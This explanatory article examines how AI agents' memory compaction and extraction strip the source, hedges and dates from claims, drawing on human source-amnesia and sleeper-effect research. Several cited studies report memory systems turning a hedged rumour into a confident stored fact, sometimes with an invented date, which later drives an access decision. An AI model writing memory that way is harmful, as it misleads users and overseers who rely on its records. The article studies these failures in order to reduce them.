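# Source amnesia in AI agents: how user claims and tool results become unattributed memories

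## What an agent's memory keeps and what it drops

Psychologists use the term "source amnesia" for remembering a fact but forgetting where, when or from whom one learned it. Something similar happens in AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through many steps, calling tools (such as a web search or a database query) and reading the text they return, called tool results. On a long job, its history grows too long to keep in full, so a model rewrites it as a shorter summary or brief notes. The rewriting tends to keep what people and tools asserted, but drop who or what asserted it, when, and with how much certainty. Steps or weeks later, the agent reads the bare assertion and acts on it.

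### Why an agent shortens its history

Each time an agent calls its language model, the surrounding software has to send everything the model should take into account. The maximum size of this input is the context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the software sends the history, the model requests a tool, and the software runs the tool, appends the result and sends the whole history back to the model. The history grows with each cycle unless it is shortened.

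The history also grows fast. In *Context engineering*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, He (2026) had an agent read eight review articles on ageing in worms, mice, yeast and other laboratory organisms. After five turns the history stood at 335,279 tokens, 96% of it the text of the articles. Earlier models with a window of 200,000 tokens would have stopped partway through. Newer windows are larger (Claude Fable 5 accepts a million tokens), but *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) lists two other problems: responses slow down as the input gets longer, and the quality of the model's reasoning falls well before the window is full, an effect engineers call context rot.

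Agents often keep the full transcript on disk. The constraint is the cost of having a model read it, not storage. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, with Claude Fable 5, making a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history every time the user asks something would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes per question. So most deployed agents summarise once and carry the summary forward, and the model doesn't see the original wording even though it usually survives in a file.

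### Two kinds of memory write

In a memory write, a model turns part of the history into a summary or a stored note. One kind, compaction, replaces a long running history with a shorter summary so that the same job can continue. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that compaction usually starts when the context window is 90–95% full and that some systems keep recent turns word for word. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that some systems start compaction much sooner. For example, the default trigger in He's guide is 150,000 tokens, on a model with a million-token window.

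In He's run, a 2,783-token summary replaced about 330,000 tokens. He then searched the summary for six details and found the three central facts, such as the median lifespan of a roundworm, but none of the three figures from appendix tables. This is a sensible test of what compaction loses, but He didn't check whether the summary recorded which article each fact came from.

Compaction also repeats. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains that after each round, the summary is the agent's only record of that stretch of history and is also used to write the next summary. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that a single round is equivalent to a problem in communication theory. A sender sees the history and writes one message of limited length before anyone knows the question. A receiver then gets the question and has to answer from the message alone, with no way to ask the sender who made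 a claim.

Some ways of shortening an agent's history don't rewrite it. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) describes truncation as discarding earlier interactions. Tool-result clearing, another technique in He's guide, replaces old tool results with a placeholder but keeps the record of the call, so the agent can still see that it queried a database but not what the query returned. Compaction is liable to keep the answer and lose the record of the query.

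The other kind of memory write is extraction. A model reads a conversation, picks out what seems worth keeping and stores each item as a separate note, which the agent can fetch in a later session. Mem0, a memory product for agents, uses a language model to pull "key facts, decisions, or preferences" from messages, and it ranks the stored notes whenever the agent searches. Extraction is attractive because it saves tokens. *Mem0* (2025), the product's own paper, reports using over 90% fewer tokens than the full conversation would.

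*Self-Evolving LLM Memory Extraction Across Heterogeneous Tasks* (2026) reprints a Mem0 prompt whose sample notes include "Name is John" and "Looking for a restaurant in San Francisco". Both are fragments that don't record who was speaking. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes the general process as turning raw streams of events into reusable stores of facts. Facts in this format need not include the participants or time of the original event.

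### Three claims and their standing

Take an invented case. An agent is helping someone prepare for a work trip. The user writes, "I think the deadline is 12 March, Dana mentioned it." A web search returns a page with the information that visa processing takes ten working days. A database query returns that an invoice is unpaid. Many steps later the history nears its limit, and a model compacts it to this:

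> The deadline is 12 March. Visa processing takes ten working days. The invoice is unpaid.

Each of these sentences is a claim, something that can be true or false. "Dana mentioned it" was an attribution, the words or field that identify who or what a claim came from. "I think" was a hedge, a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain. The date of a claim is when someone made it or when it held. It's easy to confuse with a date inside the claim, such as 12 March, which is what the user was talking about, not when the user said it. The summary kept the three claims but dropped their standing, which is everything that tells a reader how far to trust a claim, including its attribution, hedges and date.

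| Claim | Source | Hedge | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deadline is 12 March | Dana, by way of the user | "I think" | The user's message; when Dana spoke is unknown |
| Visa processing takes ten working days | A web page | None | Whenever someone last updated the page |
| The invoice is unpaid | The database | None | The moment of the query |

Part of that standing comes from the role label that an agent's history gives each message, such as user, assistant or tool, and people don't repeat that information in the text. Compaction takes in user messages, tool results and even earlier summaries, which in He's words are "all flattened into the summary". A label survives only if the summarising model writes it into the summary.

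The three claims also differ in reliability, meaning how often a given source is right about a given kind of claim, but they look alike in the summary. Most people would consider the database the most reliable, at least at the time of the query. The visa page could belong to an embassy or a travel blog. The deadline is a second-hand recollection from someone who said they were unsure.

### Why a check for hallucination passes the summary

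A hallucination in a summary is content that nothing in the source supports. A checker that compares the three sentences with the history finds a match for each, so the summary passes. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, calls this failure "factwashing" and distinguishes it from hallucination because a factuality metric scores the result as correct. In Kwon's opening example, a memory system receives the message "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and stores that Alice "was elevated to administrator status" on a given date. A later step grants her access based on that memory. The example also adds an unsupported detail, since nobody said Alice became an administrator. The deadline sentence adds no such detail.

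A summary that turns "I think the deadline is 12 March" into "The deadline is 12 March" asserts more than the user did, so it seems a strict enough check should fail it. But when Kwon gave two Claude models pairs of source and stored note and asked whether the note would mislead a later reader, both missed many such problems. On notes from a real extraction step, the smaller model missed fourteen of the twenty that a human labeller had flagged, with explanations such as that the memory "accurately captures the core fact". The larger one missed half. Kwon tested only one prompt on the two models and allows that different wording might do better. Still, the models were checking whether the claim had survived, which is what people normally want from a summary. That is enough for a news digest, which can drop "according to the AP", as Kwon points out, but someone reading an agent's memory later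 has nothing else to go on.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *When Memory Becomes Authority* by comparing histories instead of texts. They build pairs of histories that differ only in who made a claim, and show how both can end up as the same stored note. "The user lives in Seattle" might come from the user or from a third party whom the user never endorsed. Likewise, the summary could still read "The deadline is 12 March" if the user had pasted in a signed letter from the organisers. A reader can't tell from that sentence which history it came from, and this can be a problem even when the claim is true.

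Usage of "hallucination" varies. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), another survey, applies the term "memorization hallucinations" to cases where an agent assumes that its memory is accurate without checking it. It seems better to keep "hallucination" for invented content, because finding invented content means comparing the claim itself with the history, while finding lost standing means comparing everything around the claim. Lost standing is not always the bigger problem. Of 29 bad notes that Kwon identified in a sample made from business email, 27 were wrong, invented or inferred, and only two had lost their standing or scope. The share with lost standing is much larger when the conversation is full of hearsay.

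### First-person memory

First-person memory means notes that an agent reads as its own knowledge rather than as someone's report. For example, "The user heard from Dana that the deadline is 12 March" is a report, but "The deadline is 12 March" names no source, so by default the agent treats it as its own claim.

Compaction encourages this. The default prompt that He reproduces describes the transcript as written by the model and requests a summary "so you can continue to make progress". The summary from the ageing project begins "I am a biology research analyst". The summary's placement also matters. A short demonstration program in the same guide feeds the summary back as a user message, while the full version puts it in the assistant's own turn. Either way, a single role label covers Dana's remark, the web page and the database. The unpaid invoice then looks like something the user said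 in the first case, and like something the agent worked out in the second.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a system stores a note without data on its source, any later check can inspect only the note's wording. For example, if a note gives a date but omits that Dana mentioned it, a reader can't tell whom to ask about the date and sees no reason to ask. This practical problem arises whether or not a language model "knows" things in some richer sense.

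Wang and colleagues also want memories to distinguish among raw observations, extracted facts and inferences. Suppose the agent adds the note "There is time to get the visa before the deadline." The agent inferred this from Dana's half-remembered date and an unidentified web page, but the note looks just like the record from the database because both are written in the same flat style.

### Losing the source, the hedge or the date

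A note can lose a claim's source, its certainty or the time at which it held, and still keep the others. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) proposes a note format that gives each of these its own field, alongside one for the claim itself.

The memory "The deadline is probably 12 March" has lost its source, so a reader knows to be careful but not whom to consult. Apart from helping an agent judge what is likely to be true, the source also affects what the agent may do. Zhan and colleagues give the example of a calendar tool, which can establish that a time slot is free but not that the user wants to book it. By the same reasoning, a database record of an unpaid invoice is not an instruction from the user to pay it.

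The note "Dana mentioned that the deadline is 12 March" keeps its source but has lost its hedge, so an agent reading it knows whom to ask but has less reason to ask. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested the effects of source and hedge separately, giving agents the same false claim about a person's access rights with and without a named source and with and without a hedge. The agents' decisions depended far more on how confidently the claim was worded than on its source. If this holds generally, a note that keeps the source but loses the hedge may not be much safer than the bare claim.

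Losing the date does the most damage to claims that came from the best sources. "The invoice is unpaid" needed no hedge when the database returned it. If the client pays the next morning, the note becomes false, and nothing in it shows its age. Kwon built sessions in which Alice really had been an administrator but had since lost the role. When the conversation included the change, both memory products tested updated their notes. When the change happened elsewhere and never reached the memory store, both kept the unqualified statement that Alice had received the promotion.

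Product design can make this more likely. Cloudflare's agent memory service sorts notes into types. Cloudflare defines facts as "stable knowledge about a person, project, or tool", and a newer fact on a topic displaces the older one in search results. The unpaid invoice would presumably count as a fact, and the service would treat it as current until somebody mentioned the payment.

Memory systems can also add dates that were not in the source. In one test in Kwon's *FACTWASH*, Mem0 was given a rumour that Alice "now has admin access after the reorg" and stored a promotion "around late July or early August 2026". With the hedge dropped and a date added, the rumour looks like an official personnel record.

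A memory write can also drop a claim entirely, which Kwon counts as a separate failure. This might be the milder failure in the case of the deadline, because an agent with no note about it has to ask the user again, whereas an agent whose memory reads "The deadline is 12 March" has no reason to ask.

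## How people forget where they learned a fact

The term "source amnesia" comes from hypnosis research by Evans and Thorn, whose paper *Two types of posthypnotic amnesia* appeared in 1966. *On the mechanism of posthypnotic amnesia* (Orne, 1966) describes how the experimenters told hypnotised volunteers little-known facts, such as that amethyst turns yellow when heated. After waking, some volunteers who claimed to remember nothing of the session could still say what colour amethyst turns when heated. When the experimenters asked how they knew, these volunteers came up with an explanation, perhaps that they must have read it in the newspaper.

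Orne adds that everyone has memories like this. Most people know about Columbus but don't remember who told them. This does no harm, because the fact is well established whoever taught it. Forgetting a source matters when knowing it would change how much someone should trust the claim, as with Dana's half-remembered deadline.

### Patients who didn't know that anyone had told them

Doctors had seen more extreme cases in people with amnesia. In 1911 Claparède read a story to one such patient. A few minutes later she could recall some of the details, but she denied that anyone had read her a story and said the idea had just passed through her mind.

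Claparède's patient couldn't mix up two people, because Claparède was the only possible source. In experiments on healthy students, the students had to pick one of the experimental sources, so they couldn't answer that nobody had told them. *Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984) made both errors possible. Two experimenters sat at opposite ends of a table and asked patients about invented facts, such as what job Bob Hope's father had. If the patient didn't know, the experimenter gave the answer ("fireman"). The same question came up again after one or four others, and patients who now got it right had to say how they knew. They couldn't have learned the invented facts anywhere else, but the experimenters also asked ten questions about real facts, such as what sport Babe Ruth played, so that "school" or "television" was sometimes a sensible answer.

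The eight patients, whose conditions included early Alzheimer's disease, head injury and encephalitis, recalled 30% of the invented facts. For 39% of the facts they recalled, they didn't remember that either experimenter had told them. They mostly said they had guessed or worked out the answer, and otherwise named a false source. One patient correctly answered that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats, but said she had got this from a newspaper article.

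Schacter and colleagues reserve the term "source amnesia" for cases where someone recalls a fact but not that an experimenter told them. They use "source forgetting" for the milder error of remembering that an experimenter told them the fact but naming the wrong experimenter.

Schacter and colleagues then tested 24 students, half of them after 20 minutes and half after a week. After a week, the students recalled 31% of the facts, about the same as the patients had after seconds or minutes. For just 6% of the facts they recalled, the students forgot that an experimenter was the source. They picked the wrong experimenter for 36%, up from 12% after 20 minutes. Weak memory alone therefore doesn't explain the patients' source amnesia, since healthy people often confuse their sources but seldom forget within a week that they had one. The amount of source amnesia varied greatly among the patients,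 and those with more of it tended to do worse on tests sensitive to frontal-lobe damage, although the researchers looked for this pattern only afterwards and in just eight people.

With more sources, healthy people mix them up within minutes. In *Who Said What?*, Hanway, Akehurst and colleagues (2024) had 102 people play a police interviewer and watch recordings of five witnesses to the same nightclub assault. After five minutes of number puzzles, they answered multiple-choice questions about details that only one witness had given. Those who only watched got 83% right, and those who also wrote follow-up questions during the interviews got 77%. But both groups correctly identified which witness had given a detail only 40–43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The witnesses were all women of similar age telling much the same story, which probably made the task harder.

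### Inferring a source

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) gives the most influential explanation of these errors. It proposes that memories have no label identifying their source, and that people work out the source when they need it, using whatever else they remember.

People work out where they learned something partly from perceptual detail. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and so might conclude that it was on the radio. Context also helps, such as where and when something happened, as do traces of one's own thinking. *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* explains that memories of working something out typically contain more mental effort and less sight and sound than memories of being told. People also go by what is plausible.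 In an example from *Source memory for advertisements*, someone decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. This works as long as sources behave as expected, but otherwise it misleads people.

Garrison and colleagues tested one prediction of the framework. They showed or played familiar word pairs, such as "Laurel and Hardy", to 45 people. Sometimes they left out the second word, and participants had to supply it. Participants then said the pair aloud or silently to themselves, and later had to say whether they had perceived or imagined the second word. If people judge by perceptual detail, they should make more mistakes with pairs they heard, because an imagined word resembles a voice more than it resembles text on a screen. Participants did make more mistakes with those pairs. They also mistook imagined words for perceived ones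 more often than the reverse.

People can use a source's reliability to decide what to believe without remembering the source. According to *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance*, people tend to update their beliefs when they consider the source reliable, but they seem to store most beliefs without a record of where they came from. If so, someone who hears a rumour from an unreliable colleague could only half believe it, and stay doubtful long after forgetting who told them.

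### Separating memory from guessing

If people infer sources, a correct answer doesn't prove that they remembered the source. When the amnesic patients named an experimenter, they were right 74% of the time if the same person had asked the question both times, but 42% of the time if the other experimenter had asked it the second time. Someone who had no memory of the source but tended to name whoever was asking would produce the same pattern.

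Batchelder and Riefer, and later Bayen and colleagues, developed multinomial models of source memory that treat each answer as the result of remembering the item, remembering its source, guessing, or some combination of these.

Suppose Dana and Lee each tell someone 100 facts. Later the person recognises 80 of Dana's and 80 of Lee's, and remembers the source of half of each set. The person has to guess the source of Dana's other 40 facts. If the guesses split evenly between Dana and Lee, 20 are right, so the person correctly attributes 60 of Dana's 80 facts, or 75%, despite remembering the source of only 40.

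Now suppose the facts are about travel and Dana books the trips, so the person guesses "Dana" nine times out of ten. They get 76 of Dana's 80 facts right (95%) but only 44 of Lee's (55%), although their memory hasn't changed. Anyone who tested them only on Dana's facts would think their source memory was nearly perfect.

| How the person guesses | Dana's facts attributed to Dana | Lee's facts attributed to Dana | Difference |
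|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Mostly "Dana" | 76 | 36 | 40 |

The difference stays at 40 because guessing "Dana" adds the same number to both columns. In symbols, let *D* be the chance of recognising a fact, *d* the chance of remembering the source of a recognised fact, and *g* the chance of guessing "Dana". Then:

- share of Dana's facts attributed to Dana = *D* × *d* + *D* × (1 − *d*) × *g*
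- share of Lee's facts attributed to Dana = *D* × (1 − *d*) × *g*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *D* × *d*, which is 0.4 here. Dividing by *D*, which is 0.8, gives *d* = 0.5. The full models also allow for guesses about facts the person doesn't recognise, and researchers estimate these guesses by mixing new facts into the test.

Human source memory looks much worse after correcting for guessing. A week later, the students in Schacter and colleagues' experiment picked the right experimenter 64% of the time when they named one at all. If their guesses were split evenly between the two experimenters, they remembered the experimenter for about 28% of those facts. On the same assumption, Hanway and colleagues' mock interviewers remembered the witness for 25–29% of the details.

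### When forgetting the source changes belief

Forgetting a source can make people believe something that the source would have ruled out. In *Becoming Famous Overnight* (1989), Jacoby, Kelley and colleagues had people read a list of names and told them that nobody on it was famous. They then mixed those names with new ones, some famous and some not, and asked which were famous. When tested straight away, people were less likely to pick a name from the list than a new name that wasn't famous. After a day, people were more likely to pick the name from the list. It still seemed familiar, but they had forgotten where they had read it.

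Begg, Anas and Farinacci found something similar for factual statements in *Dissociation of Processes in Belief* (1992). They attributed statements to men or women and told participants that one sex's statements were false. Participants later rated those statements as less true than the ones from the truthful sex, so they hadn't completely forgotten who said what. But they rated them as truer than statements they had never come across. Having met a statement before made it more believable, even when it came from a supposed liar, and only remembering the liar counted against it. (Persuasion researchers have studied a related change over time, called the sleeper effect.)

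### Losing the source within seconds

People can fail to report a source almost immediately. In *Rapid source forgetting across modalities*, Delooze, Guitard and colleagues (2024) repeated and extended a 2018 experiment by Chen and colleagues. Participants saw a colour word in black letters and a coloured square, one after the other, each for about a sixth of a second. They then clicked to indicate whether the two matched. After 48 rounds, the researchers unexpectedly asked them what colour the square was.

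When the colours differed and the square had come second, 60% of participants got the square's colour wrong, mostly by choosing the colour that the word had named. When the square had come first, only about 10% did. The pattern was much the same when the question was about the word. Each group had only about 20 people and each person could be surprised only once, so the percentages are rough. The result is still odd, because participants must have taken in both colours to compare them, yet many couldn't tell which colour had come from the word and which from the square.

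Chen and colleagues argue that people never stored the format, rather than forgetting it, because they didn't expect to need it. They also argue that when in doubt, people chose whichever colour had come first. When the researchers asked outright whether a colour had appeared as a word or as a square, people did about as well as chance. But people can store this information if they have a reason to. Participants in Delooze and colleagues' first experiment made errors only about 6% of the time after the surprise question, when they knew it might come up again.

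### How far the comparison with agents holds

None of these experiments involved AI, and an agent starts out better placed than a person. Its messages have role labels until a memory write drops them, whereas on Johnson and colleagues' account a human memory never had a label. A person who names the wrong source has therefore made a bad inference, while an agent whose note lacks a source has lost a record. The agent's problem looks easier to fix, because software can copy the label into the note. But a role label identifies only the immediate source, such as the user. Dana's name was in the user's sentence, so it survives only if the summarising model keeps those words.

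People and agents also lose information about sources at different times. The students picked the wrong experimenter three times as often after a week as after 20 minutes. But a note such as "The deadline is 12 March" lacks its source from the moment a model writes it, and it loses more information only if a model rewrites it. So human forgetting curves probably don't apply to agents, and the number of rewrites should be a better guide to what an agent has lost than the number of days.

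People who forget where they learned something often still remember clues to the source. Huang and Shanks (2021), in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, discuss evidence that even vague impressions, such as whether something was pleasant, can help people recollect a source. A bare note doesn't preserve a voice or page layout, so its reader has only plausibility to go by.

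In the multinomial model, *d* is close to 1 for a note that includes its source and 0 for a note that doesn't. Without a recorded source, any answer about where the note came from is a guess. Tests of agents therefore need to correct for guessing, as tests of people do. If 90% of an agent's notes came from the user, it could score 90% by answering "the user" every time, even if it had kept no sources.

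Source amnesia seems the closer match of the two human errors. When the patients didn't remember being told a fact, they usually thought they had guessed it or worked it out. An agent that reads "The deadline is 12 March" in a summary written in its own voice is in much the same position. If the software marks the sentence as a stored memory, the agent is more like the students, who knew that a fact came from the experiment but not which experimenter had told them. The patients also sometimes gave false sources, like the newspaper article about Henry Fonda, but only experiments on agents can show whether agents would invent sources too.

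Agents can make the same errors of belief as people, but largely through a different mechanism. People judged the obscure names famous because the names were familiar. An agent can make this kind of error without any feeling of familiarity, because it reads a flat statement and has no reason to doubt it. The effect could also be stronger in agents. Begg and colleagues' participants still gave the supposed liars' statements less credit than the others, because they remembered some of the sources. An agent whose notes contain no attributions can't discount any statement because of its source. A person may also stay doubtful about a rumour after forgetting who passed it on, but an agent's doubt is lost unless the note includes a hedge.

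The experiment with the coloured squares may be the most useful one for people who build agents. Participants kept track of the format once they knew that someone might ask about it. A summarising model also writes before anyone has asked where a claim came from, and a prompt for whatever will help the job continue doesn't mention sources. It seems worth telling the model that a later reader will need to know the source of each claim, though a result about human attention is weak evidence that this would work.

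People and agents can recover some lost sources. By Orne's definition, amnesia after hypnosis is reversible, and the memories can return when the hypnotist lifts the suggestion. Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021), in *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, designed a test to make it easier for ordinary people to retrieve source information still in memory. An agent can similarly go back to the transcript on disk. This should be more reliable than prompting a person's memory, but the agent has to find the right passage, and a note that records only the fact doesn't include a pointer to it.

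## The sleeper effect: how a distrusted message gains force

If someone doubts a message only because of its source, losing track of the source can make the message more convincing than it was at first. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. It occurs when a message that came with a discounting cue becomes more persuasive over time. A discounting cue is information that lowers belief in the message, such as an untrustworthy author or a note saying that the conclusion is false. Because persuasion normally fades with time, the effect has attracted much research and a long argument over whether it exists.

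Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, distinguish two versions of the effect. In an absolute sleeper effect, people who received a message with a cue to distrust it agree with it more later than they did at first, and their agreement rises more than that of people who never saw it. In a relative sleeper effect, the distrusted message may stay about as persuasive as it was, while the same message from a trusted source becomes less persuasive. Both versions shrink the gap in persuasiveness between trusted and distrusted sources.

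### The first experiments

The name comes from research on American soldiers during the Second World War. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield measured soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after showing them an army propaganda film. The film seemed to have more influence after nine weeks. The researchers suspected that the soldiers had at first discounted the film as propaganda and later forgotten where its ideas came from. They couldn't test this because they had used only one source.

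Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students four articles and varied the author or periodical named at the end of each. For example, they attributed an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students considered trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, straight afterwards and four weeks later. The main results come from the 61 who attended all three sessions.

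Straight after reading, the students had moved towards the article's position in 23% of cases when they trusted the source and 7% when they didn't, after subtracting moves in the opposite direction. Four weeks later the figures were about 12% and 14%, so the source made little difference by then. The source hadn't affected how much the students learned either, since they answered about the same share of factual questions correctly whoever the author was.

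Four weeks later, 55% of the students who had started out disagreeing with an untrustworthy source could still name it, and these students had the most room to change their minds. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that a distrusted message can gain force even if people don't forget its source. They only have to stop thinking of the source when the topic comes up. This became known as the dissociation hypothesis.

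If the source is still in memory, a reminder should bring the doubt back. Kelman and Hovland tested this in a study published in 1953, reminding some people of the source just before asking for their opinions a second time. Kumkale and Albarracín later calculated how much agreement had changed among those who heard the message from a distrusted source. Their measure, *d*, is the change divided by the standard deviation of people's answers, with 0.2 considered small and 0.5 medium. Agreement fell slightly with a reminder (*d* = −0.21) and rose slightly without one (*d* = 0.11). The difference is in the predicted direction, but neither change is clearly distinguishable from zero.

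### The case against the effect

In *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, Gillig and Greenwald (1974) report repeatedly failing to produce the effect, which they had wanted to use to study something else. In seven experiments with 656 people, they played videotaped arguments against common medical beliefs, such as the belief that everyone should have an annual check-up. In the first two experiments, the distrusted speaker was a "nature therapist" who opposed modern drugs. In later ones, the experimenters told viewers that the arguments weren't necessarily factual. Average agreement after about two weeks was almost the same as at the start. With so many participants, the experiments had a 95% chance of detecting a true rise of half a point on the 15-point scale.

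Gillig and Greenwald then reread the earlier studies and found that no laboratory experiment had reported a statistically reliable rise in agreement with a distrusted source. The significant results, including Hovland and Weiss's, came from comparing a small rise, or none, for the distrusted source with a clear fall for the trusted one. The original army study did report a significant rise, but only on some of its questions, and it included no rule for predicting which ones.

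They didn't dispute that people lose the link between a message and its source, or that a reminder restores the source's influence. But they argued that both can happen without anyone becoming more persuaded. This could happen if people also forget the message, since forgetting the warning about a claim won't make them believe it more if they remember little of the claim itself.

Gruder and colleagues answered in 1978 by working out what a fair test would need. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) quote their four conditions in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*. The message must be persuasive by itself, and the cue must cancel that persuasion completely. People must then stop connecting the cue with the message, and this must happen while the message still has some force. Most earlier researchers hadn't checked whether their experiments met these conditions.

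Gruder and colleagues had students read an article against the four-day working week and underline its main points. A note from the editor then said that the conclusion was false. Kumkale and Albarracín list seven comparisons from this work. Persuasion later rose by about 0.4 in the three where the note had almost exactly cancelled the article's effect, and by 0 to 0.17 in the three where the article had remained clearly persuasive despite the note. The conditions for a sleeper effect predict this pattern, but chance exaggerates it. The first measurement is used to calculate both the initial effect and the rise, so a group that happens to score low at first will also appear to rise more.

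### When the warning comes second

Pratkanis and colleagues ran 17 experiments in search of a procedure that would reliably produce the sleeper effect. In the first 16, students read many short messages on a computer and gave their opinion of each up to 20 screens later. The average effect was roughly zero (−0.016) when the discounting cue came before or with the message, and tiny but statistically reliable (0.065) when it came afterwards.

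The last experiment repeated Gruder and colleagues' study with the article on the four-day week. The researchers telephoned 294 of the 400 students six weeks later. Agreement had risen among those who read the editor's note after the full article (0.30) but not among those who read the note first (−0.08). Only 8.4% could say what was in the note.

The final procedure had people pick out the important arguments, see the cue afterwards, and immediately rate how trustworthy the source was. Few messages reach people this way. In Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues (1986), *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?*, the same four researchers had already used the sleeper effect to illustrate confirmation bias, in which researchers keep revising a procedure until it gives the result their theory predicts and then generalise too far. The 1988 experiments also went through several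 rounds of revision. They are good evidence that the effect can happen, but much weaker evidence that it often does.

### Dissociation and differential decay

Pratkanis and colleagues thought dissociation couldn't easily explain why the order of the message and the cue matters. If the link between them simply weakens with time, it shouldn't matter which came first. They proposed differential decay instead, in which the message and the cue act like two opposing arguments, each with its own influence on opinion. Both influences fade, but the cue's fades faster when the message comes first, because information people receive first tends to have a longer-lasting effect.

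Suppose a message pushes someone's opinion up by 10 points and a warning pushes it down by 10. The message's influence halves every four weeks, and the warning's halves every week. After *t* weeks, the net effect is 10 × 2^(−*t*/4) − 10 × 2^(−*t*).

| Weeks | Message | Warning | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | −10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 8.4 | −5.0 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 7.1 | −2.5 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |
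| 8 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

The net effect never comes near 10, because the message is fading too. It peaks and then falls, so a researcher who measures too late could miss it. One of the computer experiments found a rise over the shorter delays and then a decline.

Dissociation can produce the same curve, so its shape alone doesn't show which account is right. Under dissociation, the warning would still work if the person thought of it, whereas under differential decay, the person may remember the warning but it no longer affects what they think. A reminder should therefore help more if dissociation is right, unless it is detailed enough to persuade the person again. Kelman and Hovland's result tends to favour dissociation, while the order effect tends to favour differential decay. Pratkanis and colleagues concede that dissociation could explain the order effect if a cue that comes second is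 easier to separate from the message.

### How large the effect is

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 sets of data from 24 reports. Agreement rose by an average of 0.08 among people who had received a discounting cue and by the same amount among people who had received no message, so on average there was no absolute sleeper effect. Agreement with trusted sources fell by about 0.2, so the overall result was a relative sleeper effect.

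The average hides large differences. A clear rise appeared only when the cue came after the message and people had the ability or motivation to think about what they were reading:

| Readers' situation | Cue before message | Cue after message |
|---|---|---|
| Read the message once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Read the message more than once | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| The issue affected them personally | −0.06 | 0.26 |
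| They knew the topic well | 0.02 | 0.25 |

A rise of 0.25 is small, though about as large as the ordinary fading of trusted messages. Its small size helps explain the dispute, because the typical study had 27 people in the group with the discounting cue, too few to detect an effect of 0.20 reliably, and more than half of the data sets put the cue first.

Notes disowning the message also produced a bigger rise than untrustworthy sources did (0.22 against 0.02). Part of the gap is due to the notes always coming after the message, but they still tended to produce a bigger rise than untrustworthy sources revealed afterwards. In the 11 data sets that recorded whether people remembered the cue, the effect was weaker where more people did. The length of the delay made no clear difference. Kumkale and Albarracín suggest that longer delays weaken memory for the arguments as well as for the source.

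### Studies since 2015

More recent work has mostly applied the idea to labels and corrections, and none of it is a large direct replication of the 1978 experiments. Albarracín (2017) argues that researchers can reliably observe the classic effect in the right circumstances, but that the traditional definition is too narrow.

*Source memory for advertisements* provides the clearest recent figures. In its first experiment, 122 students rated the credibility of product claims from −3 to +3, with each claim labelled as coming from either an advertisement or an independent testing institute. About ten minutes later, they rated the claims again without the labels. Ratings of plausible claims from the institute fell from 1.37 to 0.91, while ratings of plausible claims from advertisements barely changed (0.66, then 0.64). This is a relative sleeper effect, because the gap between the sources shrank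 by more than half within minutes but the advertised claims did not become more credible.

A second experiment, which included claims from an unknown source, showed that the "advertisement" label had hardly lowered belief in the first place. Plausible advertising claims scored 0.71, and those from an unknown source scored 0.83. The experiment therefore largely failed to meet Gruder and colleagues' second condition, because there was almost no suppressed belief to recover.

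*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applied the same reasoning to fake news warnings, which people see after a story has already made an impression. It found that the warnings helped briefly, but readers' bias returned with time. This fits a sleeper effect, though political loyalty could also have drawn readers back to a story they wanted to believe.

### What the effect predicts for agents

Suppose the user tells the agent that Dana said the deadline is 12 March, and adds that Dana often mixes up dates. With both pieces of information, the agent should hesitate before booking anything. If a memory write then keeps "The deadline is 12 March" and drops the warning, the agent immediately has the claim without the reason to doubt it, a state people reach only after weeks, if at all.

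The effect is also stronger in agents whose notes keep the claim intact. In people, the message fades along with the cue, which makes the rise small and hard to find, and can prevent it altogether. In the worked example, an agent's net effect would jump from 0 to 10 and stay there, because the stored claim doesn't fade. The cue must still have worked at first, because an agent that ignored the remark about Dana from the start never doubted the claim, and losing the remark would not make it more persuasive.

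Both explanations have a counterpart in software. Extraction can store "The deadline is 12 March" and "Dana often mixes up dates" as separate notes. A later search for the deadline may fetch only the first, so the warning is still in memory but has come apart from the claim, much as in dissociation. Repeated compaction is closer to differential decay. If each rewrite kept 95% of claims but only 70% of warnings, then after three rewrites 86% of the claims would remain and 34% of the warnings. (These percentages are invented.)

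The sleeper effect's most basic prediction is that an agent will rely on a claim more once its discounting cue, such as a hedge or a dubious source, is gone. In Kwon's comparison in *Manufactured Confidence*, which comes close to testing this, the hedge affected agents' decisions far more than the source did. So the prediction holds better for hedges than for sources, and an agent may not discount a dubious source much even when the note names it.

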